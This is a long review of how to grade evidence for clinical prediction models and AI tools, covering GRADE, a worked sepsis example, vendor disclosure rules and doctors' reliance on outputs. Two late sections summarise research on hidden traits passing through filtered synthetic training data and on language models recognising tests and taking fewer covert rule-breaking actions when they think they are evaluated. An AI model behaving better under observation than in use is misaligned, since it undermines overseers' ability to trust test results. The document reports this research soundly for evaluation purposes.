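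Raters need more than a statistic to judge whether studies disagree too much. The usual statistic, *I*², estimates the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. Chance causes little of the variation between very large studies, so *I*² can be close to 100% even when their results differ only modestly. *I*² was above 95% for four studies of repeat strokes within ten years, which gave a combined risk of 39% (95% confidence interval 27% to 51%). Iorio and colleagues did not lower the grade, because even a risk of 27%, the bottom of that interval, would justify aggressive treatment.

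### Choosing the claim

Two claims about the same data can get different grades. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. Raters would not lower the grade for imprecision if the claim is that steroids prevent some deaths, because the whole interval is above zero. They would lower it if the claim is that steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because the true figure could be 6.

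Members of the GRADE group have written "concept papers" that apply this idea to prediction models. The one on calibration, by Foroutan, Guyatt and Trivella, *GRADE concept paper 2* (2022), uses the ratio of observed to expected outcomes:

O/E = number of patients who had the outcome ÷ number the model predicted

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicted as many cases as occurred, and 0.5 means that it predicted twice as many. Raters decide which ratios are satisfactory. They also decide whether to grade their certainty that the model's calibration is satisfactory or their certainty that it is unsatisfactory.

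*GRADE concept paper 2* treats inconsistency as the critical consideration in that choice. In an invented example, raters accept any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, and four hospitals report 0.5, 0.6, 1.7 and 2.0. The average, on the logarithmic scale that reviewers use, is almost exactly 1. With such scattered results, nobody could be confident that the model is well calibrated. Yet all four hospitals agree that it is badly calibrated, so the scatter does not weaken *that* claim. (Even a ratio of 1 in every hospital would not be enough, because a model can predict too few cases among low-risk patients and too many among high-risk ones.)

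*GRADE concept paper 8* (Foroutan, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) proposes three possible standards for discrimination: whether the model ranks patients better than chance, better than clinicians' intuition, or better than another model for the same purpose. The right standard depends on the decision. A hospital with no warning system might compare a sepsis model with its doctors' judgement, while one that already uses a free early-warning score needs to know whether the new model is better than the score.

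### A worked grade for a sepsis model

A regional hospital is considering an invented sepsis model, which five other hospitals have tested on their own past patients.

| Test site | Patients | Sepsis cases | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hospital 1 | 20,000 | 800 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.95 |
| University hospital 2 | 12,000 | 480 | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 1.05 |
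| University hospital 3 | 600 | 30 | 0.84 (0.75–0.93) | 1.00 |
| Regional hospital 1 | 8,000 | 240 | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.70 |
| Regional hospital 2 | 5,000 | 150 | 0.73 (0.68–0.78) | 0.65 |

A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between hospitals, gives a combined AUROC of 0.77 (0.74 to 0.80). Doctors' judgement of who would develop sepsis had an AUROC of 0.70 in a study at another university hospital, and the free early-warning score had 0.75 in published studies from other places. Each claim's rating starts at high, and the table shows how many levels the raters take off.

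| | Better than chance (0.50) | Better than doctors (0.70) | Better than the free score (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indirectness | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Imprecision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | High | Moderate | Low |

The third university hospital excluded patients with an uncertain diagnosis, so its 0.84 is probably too high. But the combined figure is still 0.77 without that study, so the raters do not change the grade. They have little reason to suspect publication bias, because the vendor announced all five tests in advance.

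The model's AUROC was above 0.70 at all five hospitals, so the variation between them doesn't affect the first two claims. It does affect the third, because the AUROC was above 0.75 at three hospitals and below it at two. The claims about doctors and the free score also lose a level for indirectness, because their AUROCs were measured on different patients from the model's. The test sites could fix this for the free score by running it on the same patients as the model.

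The third claim should not also lose a level for imprecision, even though the combined interval includes 0.75. The interval is that wide only because results differ between hospitals. Ignoring those differences would give an interval of 0.77 to 0.80, entirely above 0.75. Iorio and colleagues warn against counting the same problem twice.

The hospital would get high certainty only for the claim that the model is better than chance, which matters least to it because nobody would buy a model for that alone. The hospital also has good reason to look at the two regional hospitals separately. If the raters predicted before seeing the results that the model would do worse at those two, they can combine only those results, which gives 0.74 (0.71 to 0.76). This is below the free score's 0.75, so the raters would grade the claim that the model is *no better* than the score. Certainty would again be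 low, because of indirectness and imprecision, but the hospital would get the opposite advice.

The combined result for calibration is also misleading. The overall O/E ratio is 0.85, within the satisfactory range, but in the two regional hospitals the model predicted about one and a half times as many cases as occurred. The confidence intervals for both hospitals lie entirely below 0.8. The raters could therefore be highly certain that the model needs recalibrating before a regional hospital uses it.

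### What is guidance and what is proposal

GRADE is established practice for treatments. For prognosis, Iorio and colleagues give guidance on the average risk in a broad group of patients, and *GRADE Guidelines 28* (Foroutan, Guyatt and colleagues, 2020) covers single risk factors such as age. Both start observational evidence at high certainty. Iorio and colleagues left prediction models for later papers, and the concept papers are still proposals. Brozek and colleagues cover mathematical models more generally, such as simulations of how an infection spreads, but they too offer only an outline and say that detailed methods are still being developed.

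In *Assessing performance, calibration, and explainability of machine learning versus traditional models*, Bu, Xu and colleagues (2026) plan a review of models for patients with bleeding in the brain. They state that no single official GRADE approach exists for the performance of prediction models, and they intend to describe their confidence in the evidence without giving formal grades.

Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues (2026) did grade the evidence in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies of AI models that predict sepsis and other complications after abdominal surgery. Their grades expressed confidence in the models' reported performance and in how well it carries over to other settings, starting from high certainty. For the six studies whose main outcome was sepsis, they took off a level for each of four reasons and ended at very low. Those studies defined sepsis in different ways,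 from a research definition to diagnosis codes and a simple bedside score. Evidence on wound and other infections lost only two levels and ended at low, partly because several large tests had given fairly precise results.

A hospital should not read "very low" as a judgment of each sepsis model, because Alghoul and colleagues graded the models together. One model, for patients having surgery for a blocked bowel, had AUROCs of 0.873, 0.896 and 0.926 in three external groups. Another model's AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 in its external test, which also used a different definition of sepsis. The concept papers are about the validation studies of a particular model, which are the evidence a buyer needs.

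Without agreed rules, reviewers also judge models by different standards. The 2026 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* call a prediction model "reliable" only if its AUROC is above 0.8 and its calibration has been checked in at least one adequate external study. By that standard, a model with an AUROC of 0.81 could qualify even if a free alternative had 0.85. Foroutan, Mayer and colleagues propose their three bars to replace such arbitrary cut-offs.

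Some grades don't follow from the reasons given for them. *Risk prediction model for post-endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography pancreatitis* reports moderate certainty for models that predict inflammation of the pancreas after an endoscopic procedure. It lowers the grade by one level for risk of bias and another for inconsistency, which would normally reduce certainty from high to low. A hospital should therefore check the reasons behind a grade before relying on it.

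### Ladders of evidence

An older approach ranks a model by the kinds of study done on it. McGinn and colleagues (2000) set out four levels for clinical prediction rules in one of *JAMA*'s readers' guides.

| Level | Evidence | Advice to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developed only, or tested only with statistical methods, held-back data or large sets of past records | Do not use it yet |
| 3 | Tested prospectively in one narrow group of patients | Consider it, with caution, for similar patients |
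| 2 | Accurate in one large, varied prospective study or in several different smaller settings | Use it with confidence in its accuracy |
| 1 | Tested prospectively in a new population, and shown to change clinicians' behaviour and benefit patients | Use it with confidence that it helps |

GRASP, a framework by Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019), updates the idea for software. A tool gets grade C for evidence of its predictive performance before use in care, B for evidence that it is usable or could have a benefit, and A for evidence of its effect in real use. Within grade A, controlled experiments rank highest, followed by observational studies and then users' opinions. The grade also depends on whether the findings were favourable, so a tool cannot get an A from a trial in which it failed.

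McGinn and colleagues would put the invented sepsis model on their lowest level because all five hospitals tested it on past records. GRADE raters would have high certainty that it beats chance. The two ratings are compatible because they measure different things. McGinn and colleagues wrote mainly about rules that doctors apply at the bedside, where they may misread a sign or skip a step, and past records can't reveal these errors. Software reads its inputs directly, so a test on past records comes closer to real use, although it can still miss delays in laboratory results and doesn't measure how staff respond.

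Few models have evidence near the highest grade. In Alghoul and colleagues' review, 15 of the 45 studies tested the main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators. None tested whether using the model changed care or outcomes.

MASAI, the randomised Swedish breast-screening trial that Ratti and Zuchowski describe, is an example of top-level evidence. In the final results, published in 2026 and covering about 106,000 women, AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that staff found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening.

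| | Found at screening | Came to light later | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If 93 cancers had still come to light later in the AI group, instead of 82, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have made the women ill. The trial is good evidence that AI support finds more cancers without increasing the number missed, but it does not establish that fewer women will die of breast cancer.

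The trial also doesn't show what would happen in other places. In the control group, two people read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden, but in the United States a single radiologist commonly reads each one. An American clinic would be replacing a different kind of care, and it might also have different scanners and less experienced readers. GRADE raters there would probably lower the grade for indirectness, even though the trial was randomised and very large.

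### Where an explanation would fit

None of GRADE's five reasons concerns how a model works inside. A rater could grade the evidence on the invented sepsis model without seeing any SHAP values, and Alghoul and colleagues deliberately kept SHAP separate from predictive performance. London argues that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as a consistency argument, and it supports leaving a model's inner workings out of the grade. A post-hoc explanation is also not a result about patients, and under the version of GRADE that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence endorsed in 2009, anything other than a randomised trial or an observational study started at very low certainty.

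Some philosophers of medicine think such rankings undervalue evidence about mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally have to show both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism could account for the correlation. They give the example of a randomised trial that linked prayer to shorter hospital stays, although the prayers came after the stays had ended. The statistical evidence was reasonably good, but hardly anyone would conclude that the prayers worked, because no plausible mechanism could shorten a stay that was already over.

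Clarke and colleagues also think researchers need evidence of mechanisms to apply a result to new populations, since they cannot tell from a trial alone whether other people resemble its participants in the ways that matter. They do not want this evidence to replace statistics, because mechanisms are complex and one can mask another, as happened with the heart-rhythm drugs. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, by Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, sets out procedures for assessing evidence of mechanisms, but GRADE has not adopted them for prediction models.

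Clarke and colleagues' argument is about causes, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to prediction. A raised lactate can predict sepsis without causing it. A hospital needs to know why lactate predicts sepsis in the places where researchers tested the model, and whether the same reason holds on its own wards. The link may be physiological, because severe infection raises lactate, or it may only reflect when staff order the test.

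A SHAP value for lactate could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the hospital needs medical knowledge and a development record of who had the test and why. A post-hoc explanation is therefore at most a small part of the evidence of mechanism that Clarke and colleagues want.

Evidence about mechanisms could still be useful within GRADE as it stands. Perillat and Mercuri (2022) argue in *Clinical recommendations* that GRADE plays down mechanisms but seems unable to do without them. Iorio and colleagues' guidance supports this, because it lets raters divide conflicting studies into subgroups if the raters set out a small number of hypotheses in advance, predicted the direction of the difference, and have a consistent biological rationale. For example, reviewers of hepatitis C infection in dialysis patients had predicted that rates would follow those in the surrounding population,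 and the population rates accounted for about 68% of the variation between studies.

Raters of the invented sepsis model want to know why it did worse in the regional hospitals. Suppose explanations of the model's predictions suggest that it depends heavily on lactate, and according to the records, the university hospitals measured lactate in 90% of patients and the regional ones in 30%. The researchers could test this explanation by randomly deleting lactate results from the university data until only 30% of patients had a result. If the AUROC fell from 0.80 to about 0.74, the raters would have a good explanation for why the results differed. They could then expect the model to do better at a regional hospital that measures lactate routinely, and would have less reason to lower the grade for indirectness there.

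In this example, the evidence came from the experiment and the testing records, which tested a hypothesis drawn from the explanation. Raters should not raise a grade just because an explanation looks plausible, and they should be wary of a vendor who proposes a mechanism only after seeing a bad result. This is why, under GRADE, hypotheses should be stated in advance. An explanation is most useful when nobody has tested the model in a hospital like the one considering it and that hospital cannot test the model on its own records.

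## What can be known about commercial and general-purpose models

GRADE raters need published studies, but companies sell many models that no published study fully describes. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was in wide use before outside researchers published a test of it. A hospital often has to judge a model from whatever the vendor or a regulator releases.

Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) checked the documents that the vendor Epic gave its customers about 12 prediction models against 15 reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it. Andaur Navarro and colleagues found the same percentage in academic papers, though with a different list of items, so commercial secrecy may not be the main reason for the missing items.

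### What buyers are told

Researchers have designed standard documents to fill these gaps. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short account of what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups and where it is likely to fail. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how and why. *Know Your Model (KYM)* (Roszel, Norvill and colleagues, 2021) reviews datasheets along with FactSheets, which suppliers complete for a whole AI service. In one study it cites, developers found FactSheets slow and hard to complete, partly because they could not remember details of their own modelling. Developers who kept the record as they worked would not have to rely on memory.

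When developers write model cards, they often leave out the information a buyer most needs, which is how the model was evaluated and what its limitations are. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. About three-quarters of the cards had something in the section on training, but only about one in six had anything in each of the sections on evaluation and limitations. Few of these models were medical.

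In the United States, a version of the model card became a legal requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes", which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared to a nutrition label. They covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and validation performance, and how the developer would monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

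The rule required developers to fill in the label but not to run any tests. They could mark some attributes, including the results of external validation, as unavailable. Even an entry marked unavailable was useful, because the hospital could see what to ask about.

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. The proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and cut the model-card requirements from another. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still removes the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most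 of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators were responsible for the safety of algorithms. The proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, argues that lighter requirements will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't measure what the labels cost.

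Most of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that model cards were mainly useful to the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. ONC is probably right that doctors on a night shift do not read the cards, but figures on bedside use are a poor measure of that benefit, because a committee might read a card once, reject a bad tool and never open the card again.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to require it again with every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this. A small hospital that depends on one supplier for its whole record system has less bargaining power and is less likely to have analysts who could test the model.

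Another public source is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA then publishes a summary, usually written by the manufacturer. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries of 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the studies, about 18% reported their ages, and 1.9% linked to a scientific paper with results on safety and effectiveness. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and more than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance.

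FDA reviewers see much more than the agency publishes, so they may have checked figures that are missing from the public record. Clearance means that outside experts found the manufacturer's evidence acceptable, but it does not help a hospital decide whether its patients resemble the ones in the tests. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the only federal safeguard left for those tools will be a rule against discrimination. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race or age, while vendors are losing their duty to describe the tools.

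The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the duties that would help hospitals most do not apply yet. The Act treats AI in most medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Manufacturers will have to keep technical documentation for regulators, including where the training data came from, and give users instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

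For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the duties began in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers must publish a summary of the training data, and must tell companies that build on their models what type of data it was and where it came from. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. Under the Commission's template for the summary, large companies list the 10% of web domains from which they took the most content. A hospital could learn from this list that a model was trained on content from a particular medical website, but not which pages were used or whether they were accurate.

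### Whether buyers can believe it

A vendor's willingness to answer questions is some evidence that its model is sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of vendors with sound models would supply the source attributes when asked, but only 40% of vendors with flawed models would. A hospital that starts out 50% sure that a model is sound should become 67% sure if the vendor agrees, even before reading the answer, and 25% sure if the vendor refuses. While the law required every vendor to answer, the fact that a vendor answered was much weaker evidence. Ending that requirement therefore makes asking more informative, though hospitals will get fewer answers.

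The accuracy of an answer still depends on the vendor's honesty and care. A hospital can discourage false statements by writing the answers into the contract, so that it can sue if they are false. This does not prevent honest mistakes, such as a leak that the developers never noticed.

An outside assessor can look for both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing so, modelled on business accounting. It distinguishes an audit, which mostly examines a system's results after release, from *assurance*, which also examines how the system is built and can begin during development. Assessors first fill in a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. They interview each group, including users and people the system affects, using a set list of questions.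 They then rate the work and its results against a rubric of good practice and write a report that recommends improvements.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They call the results early evidence that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system. Neither tool was medical. The researchers also applied the procedure themselves, so the trials do not show that two independent assessors would reach the same verdict, and PROBAST's history suggests that they might not. The rubric also rests on the premise that good processes lead to good systems, which Kim and colleagues say they did not test. The studies of heart-disease and brain-injury models support part of that premise, because published performance held up better for well-developed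 models.

Outside assessors also have weaknesses. A vendor may not give them the data they need, and assessors paid by the vendor have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues' definition of a third party would include these paid assessors, because it covers anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Accountants have the same conflict, but their profession tries to control it with licences and standards that AI assessors mostly lack.

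Outside checks can still reveal things that a description of the software would not. Medicare is testing AI systems that review requests for treatment in six states. In the first three months, according to Nonalgorithmic, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This shows how much the outcome depended on the reviewers, but it is not an error rate, because a system may pass doubtful cases to people on purpose.

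Software can make some parts of a record checkable without relying on anyone's word. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that covers every step from extracting patients' notes to releasing the model. Each entry includes a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the hash of the model on sale matches the hash logged for the final test, the developers tested that exact model. The table compares what such a log can establish with what an assessor can.

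| Vendor's claim | Outside assessor with access to the data | Log with hashes |
|---|---|---|
| No test patient was in the training data | Can compare the two sets of patients | Can show that neither set changed after logging |
| The model on sale is the one that the developers tested | Can rerun the test | Can show this directly |
| The training patients resemble the hospital's | Can compare their characteristics | Cannot show this |
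| The developers reported every test | Can question staff and search files | Can show this only if nobody can run a test outside the log |

A vendor can share the log without sharing patients' notes, but someone with access to the notes must then check them against the hashes. A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so it cannot be used to detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. Imanov and colleagues demonstrated their system on 498,000 synthetic notes and caution that developers still need to validate models on real clinical data.

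### Whether the information helps users

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) tested whether people trust AI more when they know that information about its development is available. Each of 320 people recruited online read two short scenarios, one about planning a customer's meals and one about setting a prison sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether a scenario said that information about the training data, the test data and the model's accuracy would be available. They also varied other details, including whether people could examine the model's reasoning. Average trust on a four-point scale was 2.4 when the scenario said the information would be available and 2.0 when it said it would not. No other detail had a larger statistical effect on this rating.

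The participants read that the information would be available but never saw it, so they would have given the same ratings if the accuracy had been terrible. Their extra trust did not depend on how good the model was, so it was not warranted by the standard in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

The questionnaire was also biased towards this result. One of its four statements about trust was that the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested. People who had just read that there would be no such information would naturally agree, and the researchers counted agreement as distrust. This cannot explain the whole effect, because ratings of technical competence also rose by 0.4 points on a scale that had no such statement. One participant said of the missing information, "It makes me think they are hiding something." That suspicion is reasonable,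 but the inference that a company with nothing to hide must have a good model is much weaker.

To find out whether the information helps, researchers have to measure whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) measured this with 225 participants who used AI to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Some also read descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

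This result is more encouraging than most of those for explanations, and the information is similar to the subgroup performance results that TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting. However, the participants were not clinicians, and the descriptions applied directly to the cases they saw. A label with 31 entries is much harder to use. Someone at the hospital would have to turn it into advice such as "this model often misses sepsis in patients on dialysis" before it could help a nurse in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested source attributes on clinicians in this way, so ONC's complaint that their clinical utility is undemonstrated is fair, but the lack of tests doesn't show that they are useless.

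Someone also has to know how to read a model's label. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined what 36 US university programmes in health AI advertise. Twenty-nine mentioned ethics, but only eight mentioned how health data are produced or how flaws in the data limit a model. None of the seven master's degrees did. Some programmes may teach more than they advertise, but many graduates probably learn that biased data are a problem without learning how to look for bias in a hospital's records.

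### Models trained on more than anyone can read

General-purpose models are even harder to judge from their development records. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A person reading day and night would need more than 80,000 years to read them all. Most companies also reveal little about their training data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their models. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the questions had changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

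Researchers who follow TRIPOD-LLM may still not know what data a model was trained on, in which case they cannot tell whether a test is really external. A model that does well on published case reports may have been trained on them, including their diagnoses. A hospital's unpublished records are a safer test, provided that neither the hospital nor its software supplier has shared them with the developer.

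Even someone who could read all the training data might miss what a model learned from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away any output that contained anything but numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

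The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that gave harmful answers because they had trained it to write insecure computer code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

Part of the reason can be shown mathematically. Suppose that the first model, the "teacher", and the copy, the "student", start with the same weights. Training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, its output then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student now learns to imitate the teacher's output on that input. If training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, the first small step changes the student's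 weights by

δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* is a small positive number. The product of the two changes is

Δ · δ = *η* |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

This is never negative, so the student's first step never goes against the direction in which the teacher moved, whether the input is a list of numbers, random noise or anything else. If the models start from different weights, each has a different *J* and the argument fails. In the experiments, too, traits generally did not pass between models built on different originals.

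This could matter to a hospital if a vendor adapts a general-purpose model to write discharge summaries and, to protect privacy, trains it on invented patient notes written by a second model. If the second model tends to play down side effects and both models descend from the same original, the product might pick up that tendency even if doctors read every note and found nothing wrong. The hospital can recognise this risk only if the record names both the model that wrote the notes and the model the vendor started from. None of the experiments involved clinical tasks, and nobody knows how often such transfer affects real products, so the risk is a reason to ask where the training data came from, but not to reject every product trained on synthetic text.

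### Models that can recognise a test

Test results apply to a model's use in a hospital only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A logistic regression always does, because it applies the same formula to every patient. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including signs of a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, had an AUROC of 0.83. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested.

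Awareness of being evaluated also appears to change what models do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. Experiments that altered this reasoning indicated that the awareness was one cause of the decrease.

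Passing a test is weaker evidence if flawed models behave better in tests than in use. In the earlier invented example, the hospital's confidence rose from 50% to 82% when the model passed an external test. If 60% of flawed models passed instead of 20%, it would rise only to 60%. The development record would then be more valuable, because it includes facts that do not depend on how the model behaves in a test, such as what data the developers used and whether they had trained the model on similar tests.

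The problem is probably smaller for most clinical tests, because recognising a test affects how a model behaves more than what it can do. A model that cannot adjust a drug dose for poor kidney function will get the dose wrong whether or not it recognises the test. The hospital can also remove most of the clues that the model is being tested by running it on live records in their usual format and hiding its outputs from the staff who treat the patients.

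### When there is no record

This supports the view that tests on the task itself are the best evidence when the record is missing. London's argument applies especially to general-purpose models, since even a complete list of a language model's training data would not show how well it summarises a patient's notes. Without knowing what the model was trained on, a hospital can have it summarise 300 of the hospital's records and ask doctors to compare the summaries with the originals. If none of the 300 summaries contains a dangerous error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%.

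Such a test is less informative about rare failures. If a fault appears in one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing it. A hospital might find the fault sooner if it knew, for example, that the training data included hardly any children, because it could then test the model on children specifically.

The hospital also needs to know which version of the model it tested. Companies often update general-purpose models, and a vendor may switch the one inside its product without changing the product's name. The 300 summaries are good evidence of how the old version performs, but they may not show how the new one does. If a hospital can get only one promise from a vendor, it should ask for notice of every change, so that it can repeat its test before relying on the new model.

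## From evidence about a population to reliance on one output

Even if a hospital has tested a model thoroughly and knows which version it is running, a doctor there still has to decide whether to act on a particular alert about a particular patient. Hanhart and Zohar think that even excellent evidence about a model doesn't settle that decision. They argue that regulatory clearance, adoption by a hospital and published performance can justify trust in the people who made and vetted a system, but don't justify relying on its output for one patient, even when a doctor has all three.

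### Colleagues and algorithms

Hanhart and Zohar start from their account of trust as reliance with the checks relaxed. We can reasonably relax the checks on people who have made a commitment and will have to answer for breaking it. Developers, regulators and hospital purchasing committees fit that description, and a clearance or a good trial is evidence that they did their work properly. But this evidence describes how the system performs over many patients, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. Hanhart and Zohar therefore want her to ask whether she should rely on each output, however much she trusts the institutions behind the system.

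One reply is that doctors already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance often can't say how she did it, and the surgeon operates anyway. Hanhart and Zohar accept this, along with the philosopher John Hardwig's view that such dependence is normal, but argue that an algorithm differs from a colleague in accountability, the pattern of its mistakes, and what its credentials are about.

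A surgeon who doubts a radiologist's report can question her and hold her responsible for it. In Hardwig's view, relying on her is reasonable because of her character and because her profession punishes incompetence. An algorithm has no character or profession, so these reasons do not apply to it. A blood analyser can't answer questions either, but doctors who doubt a potassium result send a second sample. The lack of accountability matters most when doctors have no comparable way to check a result, as with an eye-screening device that returns only a decision to refer or not.

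Different radiologists make largely unrelated mistakes, because one may be tired and another may have a blind spot. A model makes mistakes on the kinds of patient underrepresented in its training data, and it does so in every hospital that uses it. Running the model again would therefore not catch its error, whereas a second radiologist often would. Doctors do share some mistakes, as the long use of radical mastectomy showed. An advantage of systematic faults is that researchers need to find each one only once to warn everyone.

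Hanhart and Zohar's argument depends mainly on a difference between the credentials of AI systems and those of older grading standards. In a pooled analysis they cite, systems that detect diabetic eye disease had an AUROC of about 0.96 in real clinics. Hanhart and Zohar write that this does not establish whether a system has classified a particular patient correctly. Older grading standards used clinical concepts that a specialist could apply directly to the patient being examined.

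Hanhart and Zohar add that doctors usually consult a colleague when they are in doubt, while a model produces an output for every patient. The model will often agree with a doctor who had no doubts, and Hanhart and Zohar warn that this can make her more certain without giving her better grounds. Whether agreement gives her better grounds depends on how independent the two judgements are. If a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if the doctor saw the model's answer first and went along with it, the agreement adds nothing to the model's 80%. This supports Hanhart and Zohar's advice that trainees should record their own reading before they see the output.

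### Drugs, blood tests and reference classes

If evidence from groups could not justify a decision about one patient, doctors could not justify prescribing a drug or relying on a blood test. A drug trial compares how many patients died in two groups, and usually nobody can say which individuals the drug saved. The accuracy of a laboratory test is also measured in a group. Hanhart and Zohar themselves say that doctors should know a model's indications, contraindications and harms, as they do for a drug, and most of that knowledge comes from groups.

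A figure from a group can make a result about one of its members much more probable. An AUROC of 0.96 does not entail that one patient's result is correct, but doctors hardly ever have evidence that entails a diagnosis.

The objection does not refute a weaker claim. Group evidence supports a decision about a patient to the extent that she resembles the group in relevant ways, and doctors know much less about which ways are relevant for a model than for an established drug. For the drug, they know to ask about kidney function, pregnancy and other medicines. A model's accuracy may depend on the make of the scanner or how often nurses record a pulse, and even the vendor may not know this. Hanhart and Zohar's practical advice fits the weaker claim. They would ask trainees which population a system was validated on, whether the patient belongs to it, and when the trainees would not rely on the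 output. Trainees would need the development record to answer these questions.

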